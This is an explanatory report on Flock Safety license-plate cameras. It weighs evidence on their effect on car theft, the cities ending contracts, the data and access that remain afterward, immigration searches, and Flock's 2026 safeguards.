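Flock supplied the installation records but says it neither paid for the study nor influenced the results. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) reports that the fall in car theft was largest in places that had the most beforehand. Cameras may be most useful there, but thefts may also have been returning to normal after an unusually bad period.

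The paper offers less support for Flock's claims about recovered cars. In the company's survey, 42 percent of agencies credited Flock with a role in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable improvement in the return of stolen cars overall, but the typical recovery came about six hours sooner. They note that most recovered cars turn up because the owner finds them or someone has abandoned or crashed them.

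Police in Eugene, Oregon, reported a much larger improvement. They said they recovered stolen cars 30 percent faster with plate readers, in an average of 15.3 hours compared with nearly 50 hours in 2024, according to Right Now Oregon (2025). Those averages would mean a reduction in recovery time of about 70 percent, so at least one of the figures is wrong or measures something else.

None of these results measures the value of National Lookup separately. In Flock's 2024 study, 20 additional customers within 50 kilometers were associated with a 1 percent increase in clearance rates. That is a reason to share data with neighboring towns, but not necessarily with distant police departments.

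### Why San Francisco's drop is hard to explain

San Francisco had almost 59 percent fewer car thefts and over 82 percent fewer car break-ins in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2022, according to an NPR analysis excerpted in Slashdot's *San Francisco's Car Crime Has Plunged. How Much Credit Does Flock Deserve?* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called new crime-fighting technology "one of the most important factors".

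Car break-ins in San Francisco started to fall sharply in September 2023, six months before the city began installing Flock cameras, according to *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026) by GrowSF, a local advocacy group. GrowSF attributes much of the drop to a police operation against organized theft crews that began that September. Police had also increased patrols and put out bait cars to catch thieves. The police chief said when he announced the early progress that he hoped to build on it with plate readers, according to the City of San Francisco. The cameras could not have started the decline, though they may have helped it continue.

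Thefts from vehicles fell 78 percent in San Francisco from 2022 to 2025, compared with 37 percent across California. That suggests local measures helped reduce thefts, but the city introduced several of them within about a year.

Other cities have the same problem measuring their cameras' effect. They often buy plate readers when crime is high and add patrols at the same time, and crime might have fallen anyway. Crime has also dropped across the country since the pandemic, and Ingraham (2026), in *How Flock is trying to take credit for the post-pandemic crime drop*, accuses the company of exploiting that trend.

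Police also choose which cases to publicize. They announce arrests, but outsiders cannot count the searches that produced nothing useful. When police share success stories, they leave out the errors that have led them to stop innocent drivers.

### Cities that switched off their cameras

Crime figures from cities that turned off their cameras are another way to measure the effect, but few cities have released useful ones. Denver's Flock cameras stopped operating at the end of March 2026, and their replacements were not yet running in April. Police recorded 312 car thefts that month, down from 439 in April 2025, according to Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026), which draws on reporting by 9NEWS. A council member who had opposed the cameras said she was not surprised that thefts had not risen.

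But thefts across Colorado fell 39 percent over the same period, compared with 29 percent in Denver. Without Denver, the statewide figures imply a fall of about 44 percent. One would expect Denver to lag behind the rest of the state if the cameras had been preventing thefts. A single month is weak evidence, though, and Denver's thefts had already dropped steeply in 2025, which may have left them less room to fall further.

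In Richmond, California, the police chief said car thefts rose about 33 percent after he switched off the plate readers in late 2025. NBC Bay Area's *Here's what Richmond police say is the reason for more car thieves* later reported that thefts in 2026 were up about 29 percent from the same period in 2025, while arrests of car thieves were down more than 60 percent. Police therefore made about 70 percent fewer arrests per theft.

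This is the best evidence so far that switching off the cameras left a city worse off, particularly because car theft was falling nationally. But it comes from a department that wanted its cameras back, and the reports do not compare Richmond with similar cities nearby. The reports also give different dates for the start of the shutdown. KALW's *Richmond City Council extends contract for surveillance cameras* (2026) gives October, while Lopez's *Bay Area city of Richmond extends Flock contract* reports that the chief said mid-November. The council voted in March 2026 to turn the cameras back on.

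No city that switched off its cameras appears to have published full clearance rates from before and after, so the effect on solving murders, robberies and other violent crimes is still unknown.

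## What ending a contract stops and what it leaves in place

After a city votes to leave Flock, its contract determines how long it must keep paying and who may take down the cameras. Flock's standard terms from July 2025 are a good guide to the usual process, although some cities negotiated their own.

### Notice periods and fees

Under Flock Safety's July 2025 terms, a contract renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least 30 days before it ends. The renewal lasts a year or the period on the customer's order form, whichever is longer. An order form that Flock Safety prepared for the police in Monroe, Washington, set both the initial term and the renewal at 24 months, so a department with such a contract that missed the deadline would be committed to two more years.

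Leaving mid-term is harder. Under the July 2025 terms, a customer can end the contract over a serious breach only after giving Flock 30 days to fix it. If Flock doesn't, the customer gets back its prepaid fees for the rest of the term.

Flock can also dispute a breach claim, as it did in Evanston, Illinois. The company confirmed that it had switched off the city's 19 cameras but rejected the termination notice as unfounded and too vague. Evanston could owe about $145,500 for the last three years of its contract if it could not prove its case, according to *City could be on the hook for $145,500* (2025), a summary by the campaign site Ban the Cams.

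A city council can also end a contract through its control of the budget. The July 2025 terms let a public customer leave without penalty, on 30 days' notice, if it had not set aside money for the contract. Stanley of the ACLU found that the February 2026 terms made it harder to leave when a council refused funding, and sent contract disputes to private arbitration under Georgia law. According to Haley's announcement, in August 2026 Flock dropped the wording that had excluded discretionary budget decisions. Contracts that cities had already negotiated did not change.

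Money already spent can also discourage a city from leaving. Dayton, Ohio, approved $825,750 for 35 new cameras in 2024 and won a $90,000 grant for 27 more devices in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint that multiyear contracts leave cities in a "contractual trap".

### Verona's bagged cameras

Flock's July 2025 terms require the company to remove its equipment within a "commercially reasonable" time but set no fixed deadline. Customers may not remove the equipment themselves, even after the contract ends, so a city can be left with cameras it no longer wants.

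Verona, a small city near Madison, Wisconsin, had three Flock cameras. The police had paid for the service from their regular technology budget without asking elected officials, according to Bolts. The city council voted in fall 2025 not to renew the contract, which lapsed in December. The police asked Flock several times to remove the cameras, but the cameras stayed up, News From The States reported.

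404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* reports, based on city emails, that Flock told city employees not to remove the cameras. A Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely. Flock scheduled the cameras for maintenance instead of removal in a work order, and city staff eventually covered them with black plastic bags.

Mayor Luke Diaz said he was "100% certain" that the cameras had kept working after the contract ended. Flock's uncertainty about disabling the cameras makes this plausible, but the emails do not prove it. Holmes (2026) reported on February 2 in *Verona has waited months for Flock cameras to come down* that removal would begin that week. Flock took the cameras down on February 4.

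Flock attributed the confusion to Verona letting the contract lapse rather than canceling it midterm. That might explain why nobody had ordered the removal, but it is a weak excuse for the delay, because Flock's standard terms require removal either way.

Other places had similar waits. Staunton, Virginia, canceled in mid-December 2025, but its six cameras were still up nearly eight weeks later. Augusta Free Press' *Not so fast* reports that the police chief learned removal had begun when he saw a contractor on a pole. In Wisconsin, the Dane County sheriff told Flock to remove 26 cameras by May 31, 2026, and covered them when Flock missed the deadline, according to the Dane County Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff’s Office Covers Flock Cameras* (2026). Dayton also covered its cameras, using trash bags. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reported that Dayton police were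 unsure whether the cameras were still active, and that the city did not seem to know whether it could take them down.

### Grass Valley and Henrico County remove their own

Police in Grass Valley, California, announced on August 11, 2026, that they would stop using plate readers, and soon afterward they took the cameras down without waiting for Flock. Residents then saw a utility crew putting cameras back up. Officers disconnected at least two of the replacements, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*.

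Flock said its maintenance system had registered the missing cameras as broken and automatically ordered replacements. The company had not finished processing the contract cancellation, and it canceled the replacement orders once the problem became public. The police said they had sent notices by email and certified mail and got no response. They told TechSpot that Flock had received their letter but was still following the contract's maintenance provisions.

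Flock's explanation is believable because stray work orders had already caused trouble in Eugene and Cambridge. But after Eugene's case, Flock said it had added a procedure to block maintenance orders during a pause, which evidently did not protect a city that had canceled.

The largest removal by a customer was in Henrico County, Virginia, which borders Richmond. In October 2026 the county ended its contract over privacy concerns, less than three months after agreeing to another year (Moreno, 2026, *Henrico to drop Flock cameras over privacy concerns*). The cameras were still up more than two weeks later (Henrico Citizen, *Henrico terminated its Flock contract more than 2 weeks ago*).

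Flock then missed the deadline for removal, so more than 100 public works employees took down over 120 cameras. WTVR's *Henrico removes more than 120 Flock cameras after company misses deadline* (2026) reported the work on November 2. County officials said Flock had failed to meet a "contractual obligation". The crews left the poles, saying Flock had to remove those itself, according to TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county*.

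A customer that takes down a camera breaches Flock's July 2025 terms. The penalties are the loss of warranties and the end of the contract, which hardly matter to a customer that has already left. But Flock still owns the equipment and could seek payment for any damage.

### What Flock can keep

Once a camera is off, its old records expire, usually within 30 days under the older default retention period. Other police departments keep any copies they saved during a search. If a city had connected Flock to another company's software, the July 2025 terms also allowed that company to keep the data longer.

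Those terms set no specific deadline for deleting plate data after a contract ended. They also still let Flock disclose footage in an emergency or a legal case for the rest of the retention period. Flock's August 2026 terms clarify its duty to delete data after a contract ends, according to Haley. Rather than rely on the standard terms, Eugene told Flock in its termination notice to return the city's data and to remove all 57 cameras by December 12, 2025, a week after the police ended the contract (Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *City manager updates council on Flock contract termination* (2025)).

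Flock has a separate, indefinite right to use data to improve its products. The July 2025 terms limited this right to data without identifying details. Stanley noted that the February 2026 version let Flock use customer data to "support and improve" its services even after a city had left and lost access to the data.

Flock Safety defended this in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026). It called the wording standard in the software industry and said its right to use data to support and improve its services had to outlast any single customer's contract. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a trained model, but it does not explain why Flock would need identifiable records of a former customer's drivers. Flock also said the change gave it no new rights, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower wording of July 2025.

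### Cleveland's extension

In Cleveland, the cameras kept running after the contract expired at the end of June 2026 because the police still wanted them. Police went on using them until the city council could meet again, as News 5 Cleveland's *Flock cameras are still on in Cleveland, even though the contract expired* reported. The council's safety committee had voted 3–1 against renewal on June 17 because its members wanted figures on Flock's effect on crime, not just success stories.

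In mid-July the council voted 9–6 to extend the contract for six months. "We cannot have the license plate readers go dark," said Councilmember Michael Polensek, according to WYSU. The extension cost $125,000 and barred Flock from giving the city's data to outsiders without a search warrant. The police had already blocked searches by outside agencies. The council also cut off a regional intelligence center whose partners include federal agencies, Signal Cleveland reported.

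Part of the dispute concerned 168 immigration searches that Cleveland's keyword block should have prevented. Nearly 2,000 such searches had included the city's data in 2025 before the block began that November, and the 168 appeared in the logs afterward. City officials said they had come through a fire and ambulance drone system linked to the plate readers. Flock said the link no longer existed and that no images had been shared. The logs are not enough to confirm Flock's account. Even if Flock is right, the city had missed a connection when it set up the block.

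Cleveland's roughly 100 cameras are a small share of the more than 1,700 plate readers in Cuyahoga County. The city's school district had 201 Flock cameras at about 70 buildings, under a separate contract that was up for renewal in July (Hoodline, *Cleveland schools under fire over 201 license plate cameras*, 2026). The council is expected to vote on December 7 on replacing the police department's Flock cameras with Axon's (Lewis, *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*, 2026).

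### Searches through other police departments

A city that removes its cameras stops adding to the records that immigration agencies can reach, but its residents still drive past cameras that others operate. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Fortune that the data generally flows "from the bottom up", when local departments give agencies access or run searches for them.

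Before the council in Oxford, Ohio, ended the city's contract in August 2026, it considered limiting access to the city's data instead. Only departments in the surrounding counties would have kept access, out of the 2,215 that had it. Snavely, the council member who proposed leaving, objected that this would still mean "letting go of a lot of data" (WYSU, *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest*, 2026). Oxford would have had to trust each of those departments. Leaving protected the city's own records but gave it no control over its neighbors' cameras.

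Police in distant places can search those neighbors' cameras too, as the University of Washington Center for Human Rights found in Washington state. A 2026 study by Torin Monahan, a surveillance scholar, examines sharing across jurisdictions.

State agencies are another route, because their work covers every city in the state. 404 Media found that Florida's wildlife agency ran immigration searches. In Arizona, the Department of Public Safety ran 16,481 searches in one set of Flock records. It and one other agency ran half of all searches by Arizona police in those records, according to Route Fifty's *Scottsdale PD’s massive use of AI license plate tracking cameras* (2026). That total covers every kind of case, but AZCIR (2025), an Arizona investigative newsroom, confirmed that some searches by Arizona police listed "ICE ASSIST" as the reason.

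Police can search Flock without paying for it. An investigation in Arizona found that eight agencies without paid contracts had run more than 110,000 searches in four years, an average of about 3,400 a year for each agency. The total does not show how many of the searches concerned immigration. Canceling a contract and giving up access to other cities' cameras are therefore separate decisions, and a council that wants both has to ask for both, as Mountain View's did when it rejected the idea of searching its neighbors' data.

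Private customers also keep their cameras when a city ends its contract, because a council cannot cancel an agreement between Flock and a shopping center or homeowners association. If one of these customers shares its data with police, an officer can still find a resident's car there.

### A commute from Henrico to Chesterfield

Henrico County's cancellation did not end the use of Flock cameras around Richmond, Virginia. The city had 99 of them in September 2026. Chesterfield County, on the other side of the city, had 88 and a contract that runs through 2029, according to The Richmonder's *Catching up*.

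Suppose a Henrico resident commutes through Richmond to a job in Chesterfield, passing one Flock camera in each of the three places each way. The cameras would have recorded the car six times a day before Henrico ended its contract, and would now record it four times.

Virginia police can normally keep plate data for up to 21 days, which would include 15 working days. If all three departments kept it for that long, Henrico's exit would have reduced stored sightings from 90 to 60. The sightings near the driver's home would be gone, but the remaining 60 would still show roughly when the driver goes to work and returns. Police could use that to plan a traffic stop, and they need only one camera for a hotlist alert.

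Virginia law separately bars police from searching plate data for civil immigration cases or opening their databases to federal agencies. In a state without such limits, an officer with access to both remaining networks could look up all 60 sightings for ICE.

### Axon, Motorola and the data ICE buys

Some cities have replaced Flock with another company, as Denver did with Axon. Stanley (2026), in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, warned that a new brand does not guarantee better privacy and could even make it worse. His comparison of the three largest suppliers shows why the choice still matters:

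| | Flock | Motorola Solutions | Axon |
|---|---|---|---|
| National search | Yes, if the customer joins | Yes, if the customer joins | No, departments agree to share individually |
| Default retention | 7 days | Customer decides | 30 days |
| Maximum retention | 1 year | None | None |
| Storage on the customer's own computers | No | No | Available |
| Access for ICE | No contract, but local police can search for it | Direct searches through a Thomson Reuters contract | No known arrangement for plate data |
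| Checks plates against the FBI's lists | Yes | Unconfirmed | Available |

Motorola is the clearest example of a replacement that could increase ICE's access. A Flock spokesperson told ABC15's *Your car is being tracked* that the company has no contract with ICE or any other part of DHS. But ICE can search Motorola's database directly under a contract with the data company Thomson Reuters. Stanley warned that a police department contributing to that database would be giving its data to ICE without any local officer in between.

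Much of Motorola's data comes from its subsidiary Digital Recognition Network rather than from police. The subsidiary pays for cameras on tow trucks and other fleet vehicles, which scan plates as they drive. Motorola claims 500 million readings a month and sells access to lenders and insurers as well as police. The network has no apparent limit on how long it keeps the data. These vehicles can record a parked car even in a city that has banned police plate readers, so a city council cannot stop this collection by canceling its own contract.

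Axon has no equivalent of Flock's national search, which was the largest source of outside searches in Flock's logs. But Axon's customers can share plate data with other departments, and an officer in any of those departments could search it on ICE's behalf. Axon also sells Tasers to the federal government under a five-year, $220 million deal, but that deal does not give ICE any plate data.

Smaller suppliers can have similar problems. Documents the Associated Press obtained in 2025 showed that CBP had used data from Rekor as well as Flock and Motorola. Police in Westchester County, New York, a Rekor customer, had shared data with ICE, but it is unclear whether Rekor's system was involved.

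Stanley argued that a city's rules matter more than its supplier. He thought Denver could probably have obtained its new limits on data retention and federal access from any company. He recommended putting such limits into local or state law, because a supplier can change its policies and a contract eventually expires.

### Whether each exit weakens the network

Verona's mayor gave the main argument for leaving Flock even when neighboring communities stay. "The whole point of Flock is that it's a network," Diaz told Bolts, adding that it grows stronger as more people join. By the same logic, each departure makes the network less useful to those who remain, including anyone searching it on ICE's behalf.

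The Dane County sheriff had shared the county's cameras with more than 140 agencies, according to In Business Madison's *Dane County board kills funds for Flock license plate reader contract*. The county board cut the funding in April 2026, and police in Monona, near Verona, announced in May that they would not renew. The village of McFarland then dropped its plan to buy plate readers, although its board had already approved the money. The village noted that its neighbors' departures meant less data, WisPolitics reported.

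Removing cameras has a much smaller effect nationally than locally. Verona, Dane County and Henrico together removed or covered about 150 cameras, roughly one in 800 of the 120,000 that Flock claimed in August 2026. That would make no noticeable difference to an agent looking for a car in Texas. But if several neighboring networks around Madison were lost, ICE could lose most of the police camera sightings it might have used for someone who lives and works there.

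Diaz's argument and Stanley's warning are compatible because they apply to different decisions. A city that removes its cameras without replacing them reduces the data available to everyone. If it buys new ones, the effect depends on how long it keeps the data and who can search it. Stanley considered having no plate readers the safest choice.

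## How Flock answered, from denial to compulsory audits

Throughout 2025 and 2026, Flock told cities that dropped its cameras that each customer owns its data and decides who can search it. The company stated on its privacy page that customers own 100 percent of their data. But it gradually did more to limit how other agencies used the network. It started with search filters for two states, and in August 2026 it announced that every police customer would have to use audit software.

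Customers choose their sharing settings from the options Flock provides. Flock turned off National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025, two months before the first reports of immigration searches, which shows it could limit sharing across a whole state. The change kept police in other states from searching California data unless a city approved them individually, as El Cajon did, but it did not stop California officers from running searches for ICE.

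### Filters in Illinois and Oregon

Flock first responded directly to the immigration and abortion searches with a filter meant to stop police in other states from searching Illinois data for either purpose. Senator Ron Wyden's staff then asked Flock for the same protection in Oregon. Wyden had learned from the state attorney general and state police that Oregon had no statewide policy on plate readers and no rule requiring police departments to restrict their sharing settings. Flock agreed and confirmed that the filter would protect Oregon data as of July 25, 2025, according to *Wyden Announces Agreement by License Plate Surveillance Tech Company*, from the senator's office.

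A plate number does not show why an officer wants to find the car, so a filter has to rely on the reason the officer gives. It can block a search marked "ICE", but not an immigration search marked "investigation". "Investigation" was already a common entry in Spokane County's audit, and some officers had typed only "1".

By October 2025 Senator Ron Wyden had concluded that the filters were easy to get around. Flock required police to give a reason for searches, but it told him that it did not proactively audit searches or check whether the reasons were valid, according to his office's *Wyden Slams Surveillance Tech Company for Ineffective Protections for Oregonians*. Wyden wrote that Flock "takes no responsibility to prevent or detect" abuse.

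The Oregon filter also did not apply to Oregon's own police, so an officer in Portland could still look up a car for ICE. Wyden's announcement described it as a protection against police in other states and did not mention federal accounts. CBP had its own Flock account on the day the filter took effect and kept it for another month.

The filters were still useful against officers who described their searches honestly, as many in Danville's audit had. But blocking words such as "immigration" gives officers a reason to avoid them, and the logs become less informative if they do. Press coverage may already have had that effect on Santa Cruz's logs.

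### Separate rules for federal accounts

After admitting to the CBP and HSI trials in August 2025, Flock created a separate category for federal users. Federal agencies could then officially get access only through one-to-one permission.

This rule would have protected the ten "back door" departments in Washington state, assuming agents got in through National Lookup. Axios' *Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* (2025) also reported one-to-one sharing by eight other agencies there, which the rule would not have stopped. That sharing ended because Flock closed the Border Patrol's account.

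One-to-one permission also depends on the care of the person who grants it, and at one Texas school district that person was the police chief's administrative assistant. The University of Washington researchers doubted that Flock's users could fully understand and control the technology, and the later discoveries in Mountain View and Lynnwood gave them more reason to.

The federal category can't identify an agent who uses someone else's account. When DEA agents searched with local officers' logins in Palos Heights and Louisville, the software would have treated them as local police.

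### What "no direct access" leaves out

In 2026 Flock said that its trials with DHS agencies had ended and that ICE could not directly access its platform. An NPR reporter relayed this statement in a broadcast, and the transcript is on Stealth Edit Watch, a website that tracks changes to news stories. A similar assurance in August 2025 had been false, but the 2026 version is more credible because Flock has since published the trials' end dates.

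The word "direct" still excludes the route that started the dispute. The NPR reporter explained that if a city shares its data with other police agencies, their officers can search it on behalf of immigration agents. Jay Stanley of the ACLU had made a similar point about local officers who have immigration powers themselves.

On August 25, 2026, the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) and the civil rights organization LatinoJustice PRLDEF published *Flock Favors*, a report on police in New York state who had searched Flock for ICE, in some cases to find drivers suspected of no crime. It documents explicit immigration searches by police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga. It also describes search patterns that suggest immigration searches by the State Police, the state's intelligence center and the police in Lancaster, though these patterns are weaker evidence than a log entry that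 mentions ICE.

NPR's reporter also raised the possibility that DHS could subpoena Flock for the data. Customer ownership may not prevent this, because Flock stores the data on its own system and its July 2025 terms let it disclose footage to comply with legal process.

### The changes announced in August 2026

On August 13, 2026, Flock announced its largest set of restrictions so far. Langley, who had previously described sharing as a purely local decision, told Rankin and Lauer that many of them would make optional safeguards mandatory by January 1, 2027. Every police department would have to use those safeguards but could still choose its own sharing partners.

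Every police customer will have to use audit software that looks for abnormal search behavior. If it finds any, it locks the user out until the department completes an internal review. Police in Savannah, Georgia, had already used the voluntary version. That week the department fired six employees, four of them officers, over accusations that they had searched for friends and family and let an officer from another agency use the city's cameras.

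The tool is better suited to detecting stalking than immigration searches. An officer who looks up the same former partner every night has an unusual search pattern and is probably breaking department rules, but a search for ICE that a supervisor approved may be neither unusual nor against the rules. In an agency that runs many immigration searches, as Florida's wildlife agency did in January 2026, one more might not look abnormal. Even if the tool flagged it, the reviewers would work for the agency that made the search, not for the city whose cameras it covered. That city has also had less information for its own checks since Flock cut back the network audit in December 2025.

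Officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system that links each search to a specific case. Langley said civil liberties advocates had long asked for this. Officers can override the requirement in an emergency, but the software will flag the override for review.

This should reduce the number of searches with no explanation beyond "investigation". A reviewer can also check the case file, which should show why the officer needed to find the car. But an officer could enter the code of an unrelated case, and only someone who opened the file would notice.

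A real case number does not mean other cities would approve of the search, either. The two Johnson County searches for the woman who had an abortion listed the number of a real death investigation. A deputy helping ICE under the 287(g) program could open a case for the person ICE wants to find.

Customers will be able to limit outside agencies' searches of their data by type of offense. A city could, for example, allow searches for homicide and arson but block those for immigration enforcement. Langley said this would let communities use the system in a way "consistent with community values."

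This control is more precise than the Illinois and Oregon filters because officers choose from standard categories and each city makes its own list. It would have kept out the Florida wildlife officers, who openly selected an immigration heading. But like the filters, it relies on officers to choose truthfully, a basic weakness that Susie O'Hara of the Santa Cruz council had warned about in January.

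A search can lead to a deportation even when the officer selects the offense honestly. A local officer might search for a drug suspect on behalf of HSI and pass on the car's location, which HSI could then use to detain a passenger. Blocking by offense applies when an officer runs the search and cannot control what happens to the result. It also covers only outside agencies, so it would not prevent a city's own officers from searching on ICE's behalf.

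Flock cut its default storage period to seven days, with an exception for evidence linked to a case number. A week of data is still enough to show a driver's commute. The ACLU thought the shorter period could be "a step in the right direction" but called the other changes "retreads" of inadequate measures.

The critics Rankin and Lauer interviewed had different objections. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, which has sued over the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide when to search. He wanted judges to decide, by issuing warrants. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, thought the changes were "better than the opposite" but also wanted judicial checks. Chuck Wexler, head of the think tank Police Executive Research Forum, expected the right balance to come from police departments' own policies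 rather than the company.

Wexler's view fits the evidence on audits, which depend on supervisors acting on the findings. Frommer's objection goes further, because a warrant requirement would let someone outside the police decide whether to allow a search, which none of Flock's measures do. Such a requirement would also slow the searches for stolen cars and missing people that police value most, unless it had an exception for emergencies.

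### How common misuse is

In October 2025, Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, told Wyden's critics and supporters that credible allegations of abuse were statistically negligible. In August 2026, the Washington Post found nearly 50 instances of officers charged with or accused of using the cameras for unauthorized purposes, many to track partners or relatives. Even if each came from a different community, they would amount to less than 1 percent of the 6,000 communities Haley cited, so the Post's reporting does not necessarily contradict the claim.

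However, these are only the cases someone discovered. Flock has cited officers' arrests as proof that its audit tool works. The ACLU replies in *Despite new updates, Flock’s creepy cameras remain major civil liberties threat* that nobody can judge the tool without knowing how many officers misuse the system. The arrests could represent 95 percent of the offenders or 5 percent. The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to test the tool, which seems reasonable now that Flock is making the tool compulsory.

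Two investigations in Georgia suggest what closer checks might find. The University of Georgia police discovered that an IT employee had run 85 unauthorized searches, some about a theft at a private business and others about a hit-and-run involving his wife. He had administrative access to the system but no authority to investigate crimes. In Hall County, the sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85 of them, or 11 percent, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). Some of the flagged searches were for homicides, stolen cars and other legitimate work, so 11 percent is not a rate of misuse. Someone has to read the case files to determine whether an automatically flagged search was improper.

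Flock measures the accuracy of its plate alerts in a similar way. It counts fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts, according to Watford. That figure excludes misreads that officers notice but don't report.

Haley compared the number of allegations with the number of communities. This is also a problem for immigration searches, because one officer can search data from thousands of communities at once, as in the Johnson County case. A single search that a city considers abusive can therefore affect nearly every city that shares its data nationally.

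Immigration searches may not count as abuse by Flock's standards. Many states allow police to help ICE, and a Florida officer who runs a search on ICE's behalf may be following both state law and department policy. The cities that left Flock often objected to searches that the department running them considered proper. Better detection of misuse would not settle that disagreement, though blocking searches by offense category could help if officers choose the correct one.

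### Transparency portals and the Pew study

A Flock representative also told the town council of South Kingstown, Rhode Island, that Flock was the "most transparent law enforcement tool in the country." The ACLU of Rhode Island disagreed, complaining that Flock made its transparency portals hard to find and that local police departments had not made the most transparent choices about them.

The portals have helped outsiders find problems, such as the camera that was active during Eugene's pause. But police departments choose whether to have a portal, and the page may not match their settings, as happened with ICE's hotlist in Sparks, Nevada.

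*What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a study from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, combined a map of camera locations with what police agencies voluntarily disclose about their use of Flock. It found that agencies differ widely in how much they reveal, how long they keep data and how they share it, according to *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* (2026), a summary by the New York news site FingerLakes1.com.

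Studies like this are limited because departments choose whether to publish their figures. Those that do may be more careful than those that do not, so their pages cannot be used to describe all of Flock's customers. The portals also do not solve the problem of officers giving false reasons for searches, because a count of searches cannot be used to check whether the reasons were true.

Even the number of cameras is uncertain. Flock does not publish a complete list of locations, so Pew used OpenStreetMap, which includes DeFlock's data. The map showed 109,577 Flock cameras on September 17, 2026, about 91 percent of the 120,000 that Flock claimed in August but about 63 percent of the 175,000 on a separate researcher's map. Pew warned that the map's coverage varies with how active local volunteers are.

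### The West Virginia hearings

Pew published its study on November 9, 2026, the day Haley testified to West Virginia lawmakers. *Flock Testifies As Lawmakers Consider Regulations* (Young, 2026) reports that the lawmakers were considering rules for plate readers and had been trying to get answers from Flock for three months.

At the first hearing, in August, a Flock executive described the cameras as a tool for "precision policing", according to The Intelligencer's *License to Track* (2026). Lawmakers asked for details about security, accuracy and data sharing. *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions* (Culvyhouse, 2026) reported that the company had sidestepped most of those questions by late September.

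In October, state delegates gave Flock a deadline and warned that they might compel its officials to testify (Schulz, *Delegates Issue Friday Deadline For Flock To Answer Questions*, 2026). That month, four Republican members of the House Government Organization Committee wrote to Haley to call the company back (News and Sentinel, *House Republicans summon Flock Safety to hearings in November*, 2026).

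Haley appeared by video with Matt Fanto, Flock's director of product security and privacy. Haley acknowledged that several lawmakers had found his colleague's August answers unsatisfactory, but said he was confident the colleague had been honest. He said he was "puzzled, frankly, by the tone and tenor" of the exchanges since then. Delegate Tristan Leavitt, a Republican, replied that Haley's opening statement had not addressed the questions in the lawmakers' latest letter, then went through those questions one by one.

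*Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that the hearing lasted about an hour and a half, much of it on where Flock's images go, who can see them and what safeguards apply. Delegate Kayla Young, a Democrat, asked how many customers Flock had in West Virginia. Haley first said it was a "relatively small number", then that he didn't know, and finally that he believed it was "around 10, possibly now 11." He also didn't know how many cameras Flock had in the state but offered to find out quickly.

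These were basic questions about a small market, and Flock had known for weeks that lawmakers wanted more information. Still, Haley may have wanted to avoid giving a wrong number, which would be understandable after the company's false statements in 2025. The hearing also showed that distrust of Flock was not limited to Democrats or to places with sanctuary laws.

### Federal access in December 2026

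Flock promised another safeguard on December 2, 2026, in the same statement that announced layoffs. ABC News reported that the company expects to release a product within weeks to strengthen protections against misuse of its plate readers. Flock did not explain how the product would work. A summary of Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* lists "responsible LPR" (license plate readers) as one of three areas Flock will now focus on, along with drones and community safety.

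Until Flock describes the product, nobody outside the company can judge whether it would affect immigration searches. Under the rules Flock has announced so far, federal agents could still get plate data in several ways:

| Route | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ICE or Border Patrol agent uses an official account | Closed, according to Flock |
| Another federal agency uses its own account | Possible with one-to-one permission from a police department |
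| Local officer searches for a federal agent | Possible unless the law, department policy or a city's settings prevent it |
| Federal agent uses a local officer's login | Against the purpose of the account rules, but hard to detect |
| Camera detects a car on ICE's hotlist | Possible where the police department has selected that list |
| Federal agency demands data from Flock through legal process | Possible under Flock's July 2025 terms |

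Access by other federal agencies can also matter for immigration enforcement, as ATF's use of Loveland's account showed. Closing DHS agencies' accounts does not prevent another agency from sharing what it finds.

Flock's new search rules have the least effect on ICE's hotlist, the subject of EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). The hotlist works without an officer running a search, so no one has to enter a case code or an offense type.

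## The spread of cancellations from April to December 2026

Flock announced its largest set of safeguards on August 13, 2026, but local governments kept leaving the company. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists 86 that ended plate-reader contracts that month, more than in the previous 19 months combined, and another 89 in September. In Barnstable, Massachusetts, the town council voted 7–3 to leave Flock after new safeguards "fell short".

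Exits had been much less frequent in spring, with 20 from April to June. Some places had tried a smaller step before leaving. Tompkins County, New York, whose sheriff had stopped sharing data with ICE's partner counties, voted 12–1 in April to cancel. Albany, Oregon, made its pause permanent in May. In Oshkosh, Wisconsin, the council approved a Flock contract and unanimously rescinded it the next day.

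### From liberal cities to conservative counties

Los Angeles police suspended their Flock contract in July, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras are officially banned on state roads in Florida* (2026). Saint Paul, Minnesota, and Tempe, Arizona, ended theirs in August.

By then cancellations had also spread to Republican areas where few officials objected to helping ICE. The Institute for Justice lists Hood County, Texas; Pinal County, Arizona; and several rural counties in Virginia. Officials there mostly objected on constitutional grounds to keeping a database of every driver's movements. The sheriff of Wythe County, Virginia, said, "Our responsibility is not to choose between public safety and constitutional rights."

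Police chiefs and sheriffs made many of these decisions, though in earlier disputes they had usually defended the cameras before their councils. Some still thought the cameras worked but had given up on persuading residents. The police chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said, "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system."

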